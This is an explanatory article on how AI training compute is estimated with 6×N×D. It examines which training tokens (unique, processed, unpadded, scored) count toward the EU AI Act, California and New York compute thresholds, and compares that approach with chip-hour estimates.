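# Which Tokens Count in Reported AI Training Compute

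## How a token count becomes a compute figure

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train an artificial intelligence model. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. The largest language models, the systems behind chatbots, take well over 10^25 FLOP to train. Researchers use the total to compare models, and lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York use it to decide which developers owe special duties. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) give several reasons for using compute this way: more compute has tended to go with more capable models, developers can estimate the total before they build anything, and outsiders can potentially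 check it. They also warn that the link with capability has weakened, partly because newer models gain ability from extra computation when they are used.

Developers usually estimate the number of training operations as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of tokens it processes in training. For an ordinary model, the 6 follows from how training works, and N is a fixed property of the design. D is more ambiguous because "training tokens" can mean several different things, and the resulting counts can differ by a factor of four or more.

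### What one token costs

A token is the unit a model processes at one position in its input. In text, it is usually a short word or a piece of a longer one. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and the model turns each token into a list of numbers called a vector. Parameters are the numbers in the model that training adjusts. Nearly all of them are in grids called weight matrices, and most of the model's computation consists of multiplying each token's vector by one matrix after another.

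A matrix with m rows and n columns holds mn parameters. To multiply it by a vector, the chip multiplies each parameter by one entry of the vector and adds up the products along each row. This takes mn multiplications and about mn additions, or about two operations per parameter. A token that goes through all N parameters of a model therefore takes about 2N operations. This computation, called the forward pass, produces a prediction, which for text is a probability for each token that might come next.

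Training compares the prediction with the token that really did come next and expresses the error as a number, the loss. The backward pass then works from the last layer of the model to the first to find out how each parameter affected the loss. At every matrix there are two calculations to do:

- How would the loss change if each parameter changed? This takes mn multiplications, plus mn additions to combine the result with those from other tokens.
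- How would the loss change if the incoming vector changed? The layer before needs this answer for its own calculation. It takes another multiplication by the same matrix, flipped on its diagonal, so 2mn operations again.

The backward pass thus costs four operations per parameter, or 4N per token. Adding the forward pass gives 6N per token, and over a whole training run

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is the training compute in FLOP. There is also the update itself, in which the training software adjusts the parameters. That takes perhaps ten or twenty operations per parameter, but it happens once for every few million tokens in a large run, so 6ND can safely ignore it.

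The factor of 6 applies only to tokens that go through both a forward pass and a full backward pass. A model that only generates text, for instance to produce synthetic training data, runs just the forward pass, which takes 2N operations per token. If developers freeze the parameters of a layer in the middle of a model, they no longer need to compute gradients for those parameters, but they still need to pass gradients back to earlier layers. That layer therefore takes four operations per parameter for each token.

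The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which cite a 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues for the formula, offer it only for some large, dense language models built as transformers, the standard design. "Dense" means that every token goes through every parameter. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token goes through only some of them, so N has to be the number of parameters it uses.

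"Large" is there because of attention, the part of a transformer that compares each token with the tokens before it. Those comparisons involve no parameters, so 6ND misses them, and they grow with the length of the sequence. A standard transformer layer has about 12d² parameters, where d is the length of a token's vector, and so costs about 24d² operations per token going forward. Attention over a sequence of S tokens adds roughly 2Sd on average. The missing share is therefore about S/12d of the total that 6ND gives. With d at 16,384 and sequences of 8,192 tokens, that is 4%. With sequences of 131,072 tokens it is 67%, which is far outside the 30% error margin the guidelines allow. (The guidelines' own footnote compares S/12 with the number of parameters, not with d. Any model with a billion parameters would pass that test even with a context of several billion tokens, so the drafters presumably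 meant the vector length.)

### Reading D from the training run

Training proceeds in steps. In each step the chips process one batch, made up of a set number of sequences of a set length, and the software then updates the parameters. So

D = batch size × sequence length × number of steps.

D can be calculated without knowing the size of the dataset, by multiplying the number of training steps, the number of sequences per batch and the sequence length in tokens. Developers often change the batch size or sequence length partway through training, in which case D is the sum of the products for each phase.

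Consider a hypothetical dense model with 400 billion parameters, which will serve as the test case for every way of counting. Its developer has a dataset of 3 trillion unique tokens and trains on all of it four times. Each full pass over a dataset is an epoch, so D is 3 trillion × 4, or 12 trillion tokens. With 2,048 sequences of 8,192 tokens in each batch, a step covers about 16.8 million tokens and the run takes about 715,000 steps. The compute is

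6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.2 × 10^13) = 2.88 × 10^25 FLOP,

or 2.9 × 10^25 in round figures.

A developer with 12 trillion different tokens, each seen once, would have the same number of steps in the log and the same compute. The three numbers are the same for both runs, and the chips multiply the same matrices whether or not a sentence has appeared before.

The European Commission's worked examples show how much D can matter relative to N. One language model has 3.8 billion parameters and trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another has only 600 million parameters but trained on 36 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. The smaller model took more compute, and only it exceeds the EU's lower threshold.

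### The thresholds

That lower threshold is 10^23 FLOP. The EU's AI Act puts duties on providers of "general-purpose" AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. Under the guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if its training compute is above 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. The Commission chose the figure as typical for a model with a billion parameters and a lot of data. By 6ND, such a model would need nearly 17 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. The test is only indicative. The category excludes a model trained with 10^24 FLOP if it can only transcribe speech, and it includes an unusually versatile model even if its training compute is below 10^23 FLOP.

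According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements.

The Act itself sets the higher threshold. The European Commission's *Article 51*, in the text in force on 27 July 2026, presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its cumulative training computation exceeds 10^25 FLOP, which classes it as a model with systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. In the test case, the developer would know before training starts, because the planned batch size, sequence length and number of steps already give 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP.

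After that the provider has to evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against theft and misuse. The open-source exemptions no longer apply. The provider can argue that its model doesn't match the most advanced ones despite the compute, and if the Commission agrees, the extra duties are lifted. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25, where the presumption doesn't apply, if its capabilities or impact are comparable.

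The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The original developer's figure affects other companies too. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. In the test case, that threshold is 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP. If the original developer reported only a quarter of the true compute, a company relying on that report would calculate the threshold as 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP and might follow provider duties that don't apply to it.

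California and New York set their compute thresholds at ten times the EU's upper threshold. California's Senate Bill 53 defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, according to the text in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The total includes operations used for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the insurance publisher IRMI.

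For a dense model with 400 billion parameters, each token costs 2.4 × 10^12 FLOP, so every threshold translates into a number of tokens:

| Threshold | Where it applies | What it indicates | Tokens needed at 400 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | EU guidelines | A general-purpose model | 42 billion |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | Presumed systemic risk | 4.2 trillion |
| 10^26 operations | California, New York | A frontier model | 42 trillion |

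The test case passes 10^25 in its second epoch, with almost two-thirds of the training still to come. To report a figure below that threshold, a developer would have to leave about 65% of the 12 trillion tokens out of the count. Counting only the 3 trillion unique tokens would leave out 75%.

### Four token counts

There are four totals that a developer might plausibly give as the number of training tokens.

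**Unique tokens** (D_u) are the tokens in the dataset, each counted once no matter how many times the model trains on it. This count describes the dataset, so a developer could state it before choosing a model to train.

**Tokens processed** (D) is the number of positions that go through the model, counting repeats every time. It equals batch size × sequence length × steps.

**Positions without padding** are the tokens processed minus the padding tokens. Chips work on rectangular batches, in which all sequences have the same length, but documents vary in length. Developers can fill the gaps with padding tokens, which are meaningless.

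**Target tokens** are the tokens whose predictions count towards the loss. When developers train a model to answer questions, they often score only the answer. The model still processes the question, because the answer depends on it, but the question's tokens don't count towards the loss.

The four token counts can differ even for a very small dataset. Suppose a dataset has two documents, one of 1,000 tokens and one of 700, and each starts with a 400-token question that the developer doesn't score. The developer pads the shorter document to 1,000 tokens and trains for two epochs.

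| Count | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Unique tokens | 1,000 + 700 | 1,700 |
| Tokens processed | 2 × (1,000 + 1,000) | 4,000 |
| Positions without padding | 2 × (1,000 + 700) | 3,400 |
| Target tokens | 2 × (600 + 300) | 1,800 |

All four counts correctly describe the same run, but putting them into 6ND gives compute figures that differ by a factor of more than two. A plain implementation runs every position of the rectangle through every matrix, so the count that matches the arithmetic the chips performed is 4,000.

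We assume for now that the 400-billion-parameter test case has no padding and that every position is a target. Three of the counts are then 12 trillion, and only the unique-token count differs, at 3 trillion.

### Less work, or only a smaller number

Some reductions in D are legitimate, such as those that result from the choice of tokenizer. A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary can cover more text with each token because common long words and phrases get their own entries. Two developers can therefore train on the same text and honestly report different values of D.

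Suppose the developer of the test case switches to a tokenizer that needs 15% fewer tokens. The 3 trillion tokens become 2.55 trillion, four epochs come to 10.2 trillion, and the compute drops from 2.88 × 10^25 to about 2.45 × 10^25 FLOP. The chips actually perform fewer operations, and the developer pays for less computing time. A larger vocabulary would offset a little of this saving, because the model's final layer needs a row of parameters for every vocabulary entry. An extra 100,000 entries at a vector length of 16,384 would add 1.6 billion parameters, or 0.4% of the model.

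This may still be a way around the threshold, since the model was trained on the same text and may be just as capable. If so, the weakness lies in using compute to measure capability, and the compute figure is still correct. Article 51 of the AI Act addresses this problem by requiring the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to keep up with developments such as better algorithms.

Now suppose the developer keeps the old tokenizer and trains on 12 trillion tokens as before. After training, it runs the new tokenizer over the dataset, finds that the same text would have been 10.2 trillion tokens over four epochs, and reports that number. The compute figure calculated from it is again 2.45 × 10^25 operations, but this time the chips performed 2.88 × 10^25.

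## The case for counting every token processed

In the last example, the developer's figure was 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP too low because it was calculated from tokens that the model never processed. Developers would avoid this error by defining D as the number of positions that the chips ran through the model, regardless of what those positions contained or how often the same text was repeated.

The argument for counting every token processed is that a FLOP total counts operations, and chips perform as many operations on filler or repeated text as on new text. If a developer leaves those tokens out of D but the run still processes them, 6ND underestimates the operations performed.

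The smaller count, which includes only unique tokens, can still be useful to a researcher who wants to know how much a model can learn from a given dataset. But the thresholds are in FLOP, and the size of a dataset doesn't determine how many FLOP the developer used to train on it.

The rule is also easy to apply, because the training plan determines the count. Narrower counts need more definitions. Excluding repeats requires deciding whether two copies of a news story with different headlines are repeats, and counting only scored tokens requires deciding what to do with a token scored in one phase but not another. Honest developers could answer these questions differently, and a developer close to a threshold could pick whichever answer kept its reported compute below it.

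### What the laws count

The EU's upper threshold applies to the computation used for training. The AI Act mentions tokens elsewhere, in the criteria the Commission considers when it designates a model as having systemic risk. *Annex XIII Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models* (2024), as reproduced by Better Regulation, has separate entries for the number of parameters, the quality or size of the dataset ("for example measured through tokens"), and the computation used in training. So the legislators treated dataset size and computation as different facts about a model, and a developer who puts unique tokens into 6ND is substituting dataset size for computation. This is only modest support, since the list concerns designation and doesn't cover how to measure either quantity.

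California's SB 53 counts integer as well as floating-point operations. Developers can do some of the arithmetic in integers, which a limit on floating-point operations alone would miss. The definition has no exemption for repeated text or padding, so on a plain reading it covers every operation used in training.

The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines define "training compute" in two ways. For a model without systemic risk, it is the total compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". For deciding whether a model has systemic risk, it is the cumulative compute used to train the model, which is broader. As a general rule, the Commission wants providers to include all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities, and compute that directly contributes to parameter updates always counts.

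The broader meaning includes some tokens that never reach the training run. If a developer generates 100 private samples of synthetic data and trains on the best 10, the forward passes for all 100 count. If the developer of the 400-billion-parameter test case had used a model of the same size to generate a trillion tokens and kept a tenth of them, generating the full trillion would have taken 2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^12, or 8 × 10^23 FLOP. That is more than three times the compute needed to train once on the tenth it kept. However, the Commission counts all 100 samples because the developer needed them to find the best 10. This reasoning rests on what contributed to the model, so it doesn't obviously extend to operations that contributed nothing.

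The formulas in the Commission's guidelines are closer to a pure count of operations. The general formula multiplies the "number of forward passes made during training" by the number of operations in a full forward and backward pass. A token processed four times goes through four forward passes, so it counts four times. For large dense language models, the Commission gives the approximation 6ND (it writes P for N), where D is the "total number of training tokens used for training".

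That phrase alone could describe a dataset, as when the developer in the test case uses 3 trillion tokens for training, but D has to count every pass over the data because the shortcut approximates the general formula. In one worked example, the Commission multiplies the dataset size by 164 epochs. It also tells providers to count all operations equally whatever their numerical precision, so a low-precision multiplication counts as much as a high-precision one. The guidelines don't fully match the view, because they exempt a few kinds of work that chips do, such as repeating a calculation to save memory.

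### Tokens or examples

Erben and colleagues define D most clearly in the annex to the Joint Research Centre study, as the number of "training tokens processed". They are less careful in the main text. There they introduce D as the number of training tokens but label it "Training examples" in the formula, and when they compare methods they write that this one requires "training dataset sizes".

"Examples" invites a lower count because people normally use the word for the items in a dataset, and showing a model the same item again doesn't create a new item. The word can also mean a whole sequence. Erben and colleagues use it this way themselves when they describe Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta, as trained mostly on examples of about 8,000 tokens. In the test case, the three readings give very different results:

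| Reading of D | Value of D | Result of 6ND |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens processed | 12 trillion | 2.88 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Tokens in the dataset | 3 trillion | 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Sequences of 8,192 tokens | 1.46 billion | 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP |

Erben and colleagues must be measuring D in tokens, not sequences, because their estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B only works if D is about 15.6 trillion. A regulator would also notice the third result immediately, since it puts a 400-billion-parameter model below the threshold for being general-purpose at all. The second result is more of a problem because it looks reasonable for a large model and happens to fall just under 10^25.

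The European Commission's April 2025 draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, also describes training compute as roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of "training examples". A footnote explains that, for text, a training example corresponds to a training token. The final guidelines keep the phrase in the matching passage but drop the footnote, so readers have to go to the annex to learn that D is measured in tokens.

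Epoch AI, a research group that maintains a large database of AI models, includes the number of epochs in its formula. Its *Estimation* gives the formula as 6 × parameters × training examples × epochs. Each example can be counted once because multiplying by the number of epochs accounts for the repeats.

When a paper gives the batch size, Epoch AI can estimate training compute without knowing the size of the dataset. Its worked example is the original transformer, from Google's 2017 paper *Attention Is All You Need*. The model trained for 300,000 steps with 25,000 tokens in each batch, so it processed 7.5 billion tokens. Epoch AI adds up the operations in each layer and gets 3.1 × 10^8 per token for the forward pass. It multiplies this by three to include the backward pass, then by the number of tokens processed, for a total of about 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP.

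Counting operations can also lower an estimate. The original transformer had 213 million parameters, but about 62 million of them were in tables where the model looks up a token's vector. Looking up a row takes no multiplication, so Epoch AI assigns it zero FLOP. Multiplying all 213 million parameters by 6 and by 7.5 billion tokens would give 9.6 × 10^18 FLOP, which is more than a third too high. Anyone who counts repeated tokens because processing them takes operations should accept this correction for the same reason.

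### Counting what the developer expends

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose the broadest version of the principle in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*. They would count all the compute a developer uses to build a model, including work that the final model didn't need in theory. One of their examples is dropout, which sets randomly chosen values in the network to zero at each training step so that the model doesn't depend too heavily on any of them. Many of the multiplications that follow are by zero, so their results are known in advance, but Casper and colleagues would count them because the hardware still performs them.

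The main argument for counting every token is that developers can game narrow rules. If some activity is exempt, they have an incentive to move work into it or to describe other work as part of it. Proponents point to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that reported direct costs of less than $6 million for its V3 model. The figure left out the cost of training R1, the more powerful model that V3 learned from. This example is about money, and no legal duty depended on the number, but it shows how low a figure can get when the developer chooses what to include.

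Erben and colleagues treat zeros differently. Some chips can skip half of a matrix if the developer sets two of every four neighbouring parameters to zero. For patterns like this, Erben and colleagues would count only operations on the non-zero parameters. The two rules give different counts only when a chip multiplies by the zeros anyway, because a chip that skips them never performs those operations. If half the parameters in the test case were zero and the chip did not skip them, Erben and colleagues' rule would give 1.44 × 10^25 FLOP and Casper and colleagues' rule 2.88 × 10^25. The second figure is the better measure of operations performed, which is the standard Erben and colleagues recommend elsewhere in their study for models with very low-precision parameters.

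Casper and colleagues don't mention padding, so applying their principle to it is an inference, though it seems a fair one. Like the multiplications by zero, padding is unnecessary in theory, but chips running a plain implementation process it anyway. The comparison is inexact because padding only fills out the batch, while developers often use dropout and sparsity to improve performance, as Casper and colleagues note.

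They also let developers leave out activities undertaken only to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, provided they can justify this in a report open to audit. A strict count of tokens processed would include the tokens used in these activities, because they go through the same forward and backward passes as any others and change the same parameters. Erben and colleagues advise against exempting safety training, because it is hard to separate from training for capability and can itself make a model more capable. Their case against the exemption is stronger, and at present the exemption would make little difference, since 10 billion tokens of safety training would add less than 0.1% to the test case.

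### What the texts leave open

None of these documents settles whether padding counts, and the Commission's wording can support either answer. When the software ignores a padding position, the chips still do the multiplications, but the error passed back from that position is zero, so it adds nothing to the parameter update. A provider could therefore argue that these operations don't "directly contribute" and fall outside the definition for the lower threshold. The argument is weaker at 10^25, where the definition covers compute "used to train the model", but the provider could still cite the general rule about contributing to capabilities.

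The omitted amounts may be too small to matter. The guidelines measure their 30% error margin against the reported figure, so a provider could omit up to 23% of all positions and the true total would still fall within the margin. But the Commission allows the margin because precise estimates can be hard to obtain, and a provider that knows its padding share doesn't have that problem. In the test case, a count of only the unique tokens would fall outside the margin under any reading.

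The gap is bigger for images, because none of these documents defines an image token. The footnote in the consultation draft covered only text. Erben and colleagues ask developers to document sequence lengths, token counts and "similar information for other modalities", but don't name a unit. The Commission's one worked example of an image model multiplies 200,000 chip-hours by an assumed speed to get about 10^23 FLOP, without using tokens.

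Supporters of the view can reply that the general formula doesn't need an image token. Multiplying the number of passes by the operations per pass gives the right total whether a pass handles a patch, a picture or a whole batch, as long as both factors use the same unit. But a developer using 6ND still has to enter a number of tokens for each picture, and the formula doesn't specify that number.

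The Commission can fill these gaps. Article 53(5), reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 53.5*, lets it adopt delegated acts that "detail measurement and calculation methodologies" for the parts of a provider's documentation that cover training compute and energy use. It doesn't appear to have adopted one. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note in which the Commission prioritised a review of the compute threshold for the year and ranked energy reporting lower. Changing the threshold wouldn't by itself change how providers count compute towards it. Technical standards could, but as of October 2026 the Commission hadn't requested any for general-purpose models, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

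The Commission also does not seem to have revised the guidelines. *EU AI Act News* (2026), from the law firm Mayer Brown, gives them two different dates, 28 April and 18 July 2026, but describes the same threshold of 10^23 FLOP. The official download page, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), gives the date as 18 July 2025, so the later dates are probably mistakes.

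The European Commission's 2025 *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. But they state that the Commission's interpretation will guide enforcement. The Commission expects providers to document their assumptions and estimation method, so a provider that leaves padding out of D, the training token count, should at least have to record that.

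## The case for counting only work that adds capability

Lawmakers set compute thresholds to find models that might be dangerous, and they use compute because it is easier to measure than danger. An operation that teaches the model nothing does not make it more capable, so counting it makes the total a worse guide to which models might be dangerous. This is a provider's best argument for leaving padding out of D.

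The AI Act gives the argument some support. Article 51 uses the compute total to presume "high impact capabilities", so the law treats compute as a sign of capability. The European Commission also relies on recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, which states that the total includes computation for activities meant to make the model more capable before deployment, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. But "includes" leaves room for other computation, so the recital doesn't settle what providers may leave out.

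### Identical models with different totals

Gradient checkpointing, a common way to save memory, is the clearest example. In the forward pass, each layer produces intermediate results called activations. The backward pass needs them because a parameter's effect on the loss depends on the number it multiplied. Storing every activation can take more memory than the chips have, so developers often keep only some and recalculate the rest when the backward pass reaches them. Recalculating nearly all of them takes about one extra forward pass, which raises training compute from 6N to 8N operations per token.

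Suppose two developers each train a 400-billion-parameter model on the same 3.75 trillion tokens, in the same order and with the same settings. The first has enough memory to store its activations and performs 9.0 × 10^24 operations. The second doesn't, so it recalculates them and performs 1.2 × 10^25. Apart from rounding, the two models end up with the same parameters, so they have the same capabilities. Yet counting every operation would put only the second model above the EU's threshold.

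Using 6ND avoids this result because the 6 covers only one forward pass and one backward pass. The formula therefore excludes recomputation even when D includes every token processed.

### The Frontier Model Forum's brief

An early statement of this view is *Measuring Training Compute*, a short brief dated 2 May 2024 from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. The Forum's *Publications* page, which lists briefs up to 31 July 2026, shows no later version.

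The Forum would leave out recomputation because it saves memory but doesn't make the model more capable. The Forum would also leave out discarded versions and branches because the final model doesn't explicitly include information from them.

Excluding branches can change a token count. Suppose the 12-trillion-token run in the test case goes wrong after 6 trillion tokens, and the developer returns to a copy of the model saved at 5 trillion and finishes from there. The chips process 13 trillion tokens, or 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, but only 12 trillion of them affect the final parameters. The Forum doesn't discuss restarts, but the abandoned trillion tokens look like a discarded branch, which would make D 12 trillion.

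The Forum's reasoning depends heavily on the word "explicitly." A developer who trains five branches and keeps the best has used the other four to choose it. Rejected samples of synthetic data serve much the same purpose, and the Commission counts them. Erben and colleagues are more consistent because they would leave out both the discarded branches and the generation of reusable synthetic data, though they acknowledge that recital 111 lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count.

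The Forum would also accept any approximations that together change the total by less than 5%. Its examples are small operations inside the model, such as normalisation, which rescales the entries of a vector. At a vector length of 16,384, normalisation adds roughly 0.005% to a layer's compute, so ignoring it barely changes the total. But the rule covers "any approximations", and 5% of the test case is 600 billion tokens. A developer could arguably leave out nearly that much padding without having to show that padding adds no capability. It couldn't then leave out another 4% for something else, because the limit applies to all the approximations combined.

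The Commission considered the same figure. Its April consultation draft, the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025), presumed approximations below 5% to be valid, but the final guidelines have the 30% error margin instead. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers needn't track operations in detail if those operations together make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks. They chose 20% because estimates based on chip use and estimates based on parameters differed by a factor of 1.4 on average across 23 comparisons. Taking the geometric mean of the two leaves an error of about 18%, which they rounded up.

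The Forum also uses the capability argument against lowering totals. It recommends fully counting training operations done in low-precision number formats, because it considers the total number of operations the primary driver of capabilities. Its members could have asked for these operations to count for less, since each one runs faster.

### How far the Commission agrees

In the draft, the AI Office excluded work mainly by its stage of development. Research, prototyping and small test runs before the large pre-training run didn't count, and the section on measuring compute didn't mention recomputation. In the final guidelines, the Commission adopted the general rule that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. It also listed examples of compute that providers may leave out of the cumulative total, including recomputation.

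Only some of the list follows from the general rule:

| Compute that providers may leave out | Contribution to the model's capabilities |
|---|---|
| Recomputing activations to save memory | None |
| Evaluations, red-teaming and other purely diagnostic work | None |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments with synthetic data | Only through what people learn |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Can be large |
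| Training a parent model for distillation | Can be large |
| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | Can be large |

In distillation, a smaller model learns to imitate a larger parent model. In a 2025 post written with staff from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its parent's capabilities and needed 3% of the compute used to train the parent. If work counts when it adds capability, the total should include at least some of the parent's training. The same goes for reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning and so determine much of what it learns.

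The Commission explains only one of these three exclusions, saying that public synthetic data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. The reasons for the other two are probably practical as well. Erben and colleagues point out that nobody can reliably measure how much an auxiliary model's training compute contributes to the main model's performance. So the Commission follows the capability principle when it excludes useless work from the total, but it also leaves out some useful work that the principle would include.

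### What this implies for tokens

Neither the Forum nor the Commission applies the principle to padding or repeated tokens, so its implications for them are inferences. A simple test is whether the trained model would have been the same if the developer had skipped the operations.

If only work that adds capability counts, padding can be left out. Training software normally masks padding to keep it from affecting the other tokens or the loss, so removing it would change the parameters only through rounding. The case for excluding padding is slightly stronger than the case for excluding recomputation, because the backward pass uses the recalculated activations, while nothing uses the results from padding positions.

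Padding is harder to exclude than recomputation, however. The 6ND formula already leaves out recomputation, but to leave out padding a developer has to subtract those tokens from D, which requires a reliable count of them. Suppose a 400-billion-parameter model processes 4.4 trillion positions and 10% of them are padding. The total is 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP with the padding and 9.5 × 10^24 without it. The developer would be relying entirely on its padding count to stay below the 10^25 threshold.

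By contrast, question tokens that developers don't score do count under this test, because they add capability. If the developer removed the questions, the model would learn to produce answers without them, and its parameters would be different.

Repeated tokens also have to stay in the count. If the developer in the test case had stopped after one epoch, its model would almost certainly have been worse. The principle could at most justify giving them less weight, on the grounds that a model learns less from text it has already seen.

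Only a very steep discount on repeated tokens would bring the test case below 10^25 FLOP. A model with 400 billion parameters reaches that threshold at about 4.17 trillion tokens. The 3 trillion unique tokens count in full, which leaves room for 1.17 trillion. The 9 trillion repeats would therefore have to be worth less than 13% as much as new tokens, on average. Researchers have measured much higher values over the first few epochs, whereas counting only unique tokens values the repeats at zero.

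Companies that favour measuring capability don't necessarily want to measure datasets instead. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission on the Commission's draft, calls the amount of data a far less reliable proxy than compute, because quality matters more than volume.

A discount would also be hard to confine to repeats. Models learn little from a website's cookie notice even the first time they see it, so the same reasoning would discount that too. And if some tokens are worth less than average, others must be worth more. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, which had extra training in reasoning and also spent longer on each answer. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and o1-high scored 77%. Epoch AI thinks the reasoning training probably took less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train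 GPT-4o, although OpenAI hasn't published the figure or confirmed that o1 was built on GPT-4o.

If a developer discounts repeated tokens because they add little capability, it should also give extra weight to reasoning tokens because they add so much. Nobody knows what the weights should be, and Epoch AI says that researchers still poorly understand how different uses of compute contribute to capabilities. Excluding operations that contribute nothing is much easier to defend than weighting the rest by how much they contribute.

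### Who decides what adds capability

The main objection is that developers must judge for themselves whether work "adds capability", and they have fewer duties if they decide it doesn't. Casper and colleagues describe the Forum as a collaboration between major technology companies that represents industry interests. They worry that developers will move work into exempt categories, and this concern applies to the Forum's exclusions too. Under Casper and colleagues' broader principle, recomputation would count.

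The industry submission shows how far a developer might stretch this idea. It asked the Commission to exclude the compute used to generate synthetic data, partly because much of that data never reaches the final training set. But generating data can take a large share of the compute. For phi-4, a Microsoft model that relied unusually heavily on synthetic data, Epoch AI puts that share at about 25% of the pre-training compute budget. The Commission kept the compute used to generate private synthetic data in the count.

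Supporters of the narrower count can reply that counting waste penalises inefficient engineering and doesn't track risk. In the example of the identical models, the extra duties would fall on the developer with less memory, which is likely to be the smaller or poorer company. A rival with better hardware could release the same model without those duties.

This reply is convincing for recomputation, which can add a third to the total. It is weaker for padding, because padding wastes computing time, so developers already have a good reason to reduce it. A provider can also contest the classification if its total is too high, but if the total is too low, the Commission may have no reason to look at the model.

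Developers would have less discretion if the rule described what an operation does and didn't mention capability. Erben and colleagues propose something like this. They presume that all computation that directly updates the final model's parameters contributes to its capabilities, and for doubtful cases they ask two questions:

- Does the computation directly update the final model's parameters?
- Does it create inputs for training that depend on the model's current state?

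Computation counts if the answer to either question is yes. Repeated tokens update the parameters, so they count in full, and a developer can't exclude the fourth epoch by arguing that it taught the model very little. For padding, both answers are no if the software masks it properly, which an auditor could check in the training code.

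## The case for measuring chips instead of tokens

Developers can also estimate training compute without a token count, by starting from the chips. Training a large model occupies thousands of chips for weeks, and the developer has records of that time because it has to pay for it. The European Commission's guidelines let providers use those records in this formula:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × utilisation.

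Peak speed is the most operations per second that a chip can perform in a given number format. Utilisation is the share of that speed achieved in training. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, as Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains.

Nvidia's H100, a common training chip, has a peak of 989 × 10^12 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues at Nvidia (2026) derive this figure in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* by multiplying 132 processing units by 4,096 operations per clock cycle and 1.83 billion cycles per second.

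At 40% utilisation, an H100 performs about 1.42 × 10^18 operations an hour. The test case needs 2.88 × 10^25, so it takes about 20.2 million chip-hours. With 16,384 H100s, the number Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, that would take 51 days.

The peak has to match the number format. The H100's peak is twice as high with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, so a chip performing the same number of operations per second would be at 20% utilisation instead of 40%. A developer that combined the 8-bit peak with the 40% figure would double its total.

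### What chip time covers

The main advantage of this method is that chip time doesn't depend on what the developer calls a token. It includes the time spent on padding, repeated epochs and any encoder that turns images into tokens during training. The test case uses 20.2 million chip-hours whether its developer describes the data as 12 trillion tokens, 3 trillion tokens or 1.46 billion sequences.

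Chip time also covers training methods that don't fit 6ND. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It ran its network many times to choose each move. To count the operations, you would need to know how many times it ran, but the chip-hours already include all of those runs.

Outsiders can use this method with very little information. OpenAI disclosed that it trained iGPT-L, a version of its image model ImageGPT, for the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on a single V100, an older Nvidia chip. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit numbers and 30% utilisation, and estimated 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP without having to decide what counts as an image token.

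Regulators could check part of the estimate against the billing records of cloud companies that rent out chips. Erben and colleagues say developers usually consider utilisation less sensitive information than the model's design or the size of its dataset. But billing records alone give only an upper bound on the compute used in a training run. The 20.2 million chip-hours in the test case would be 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP at full speed, and between 1.4 and 4.3 × 10^25 at the 20% to 60% utilisation that Erben and colleagues consider typical. That whole range is above the EU's upper threshold, so the billing records could be enough to classify the model.

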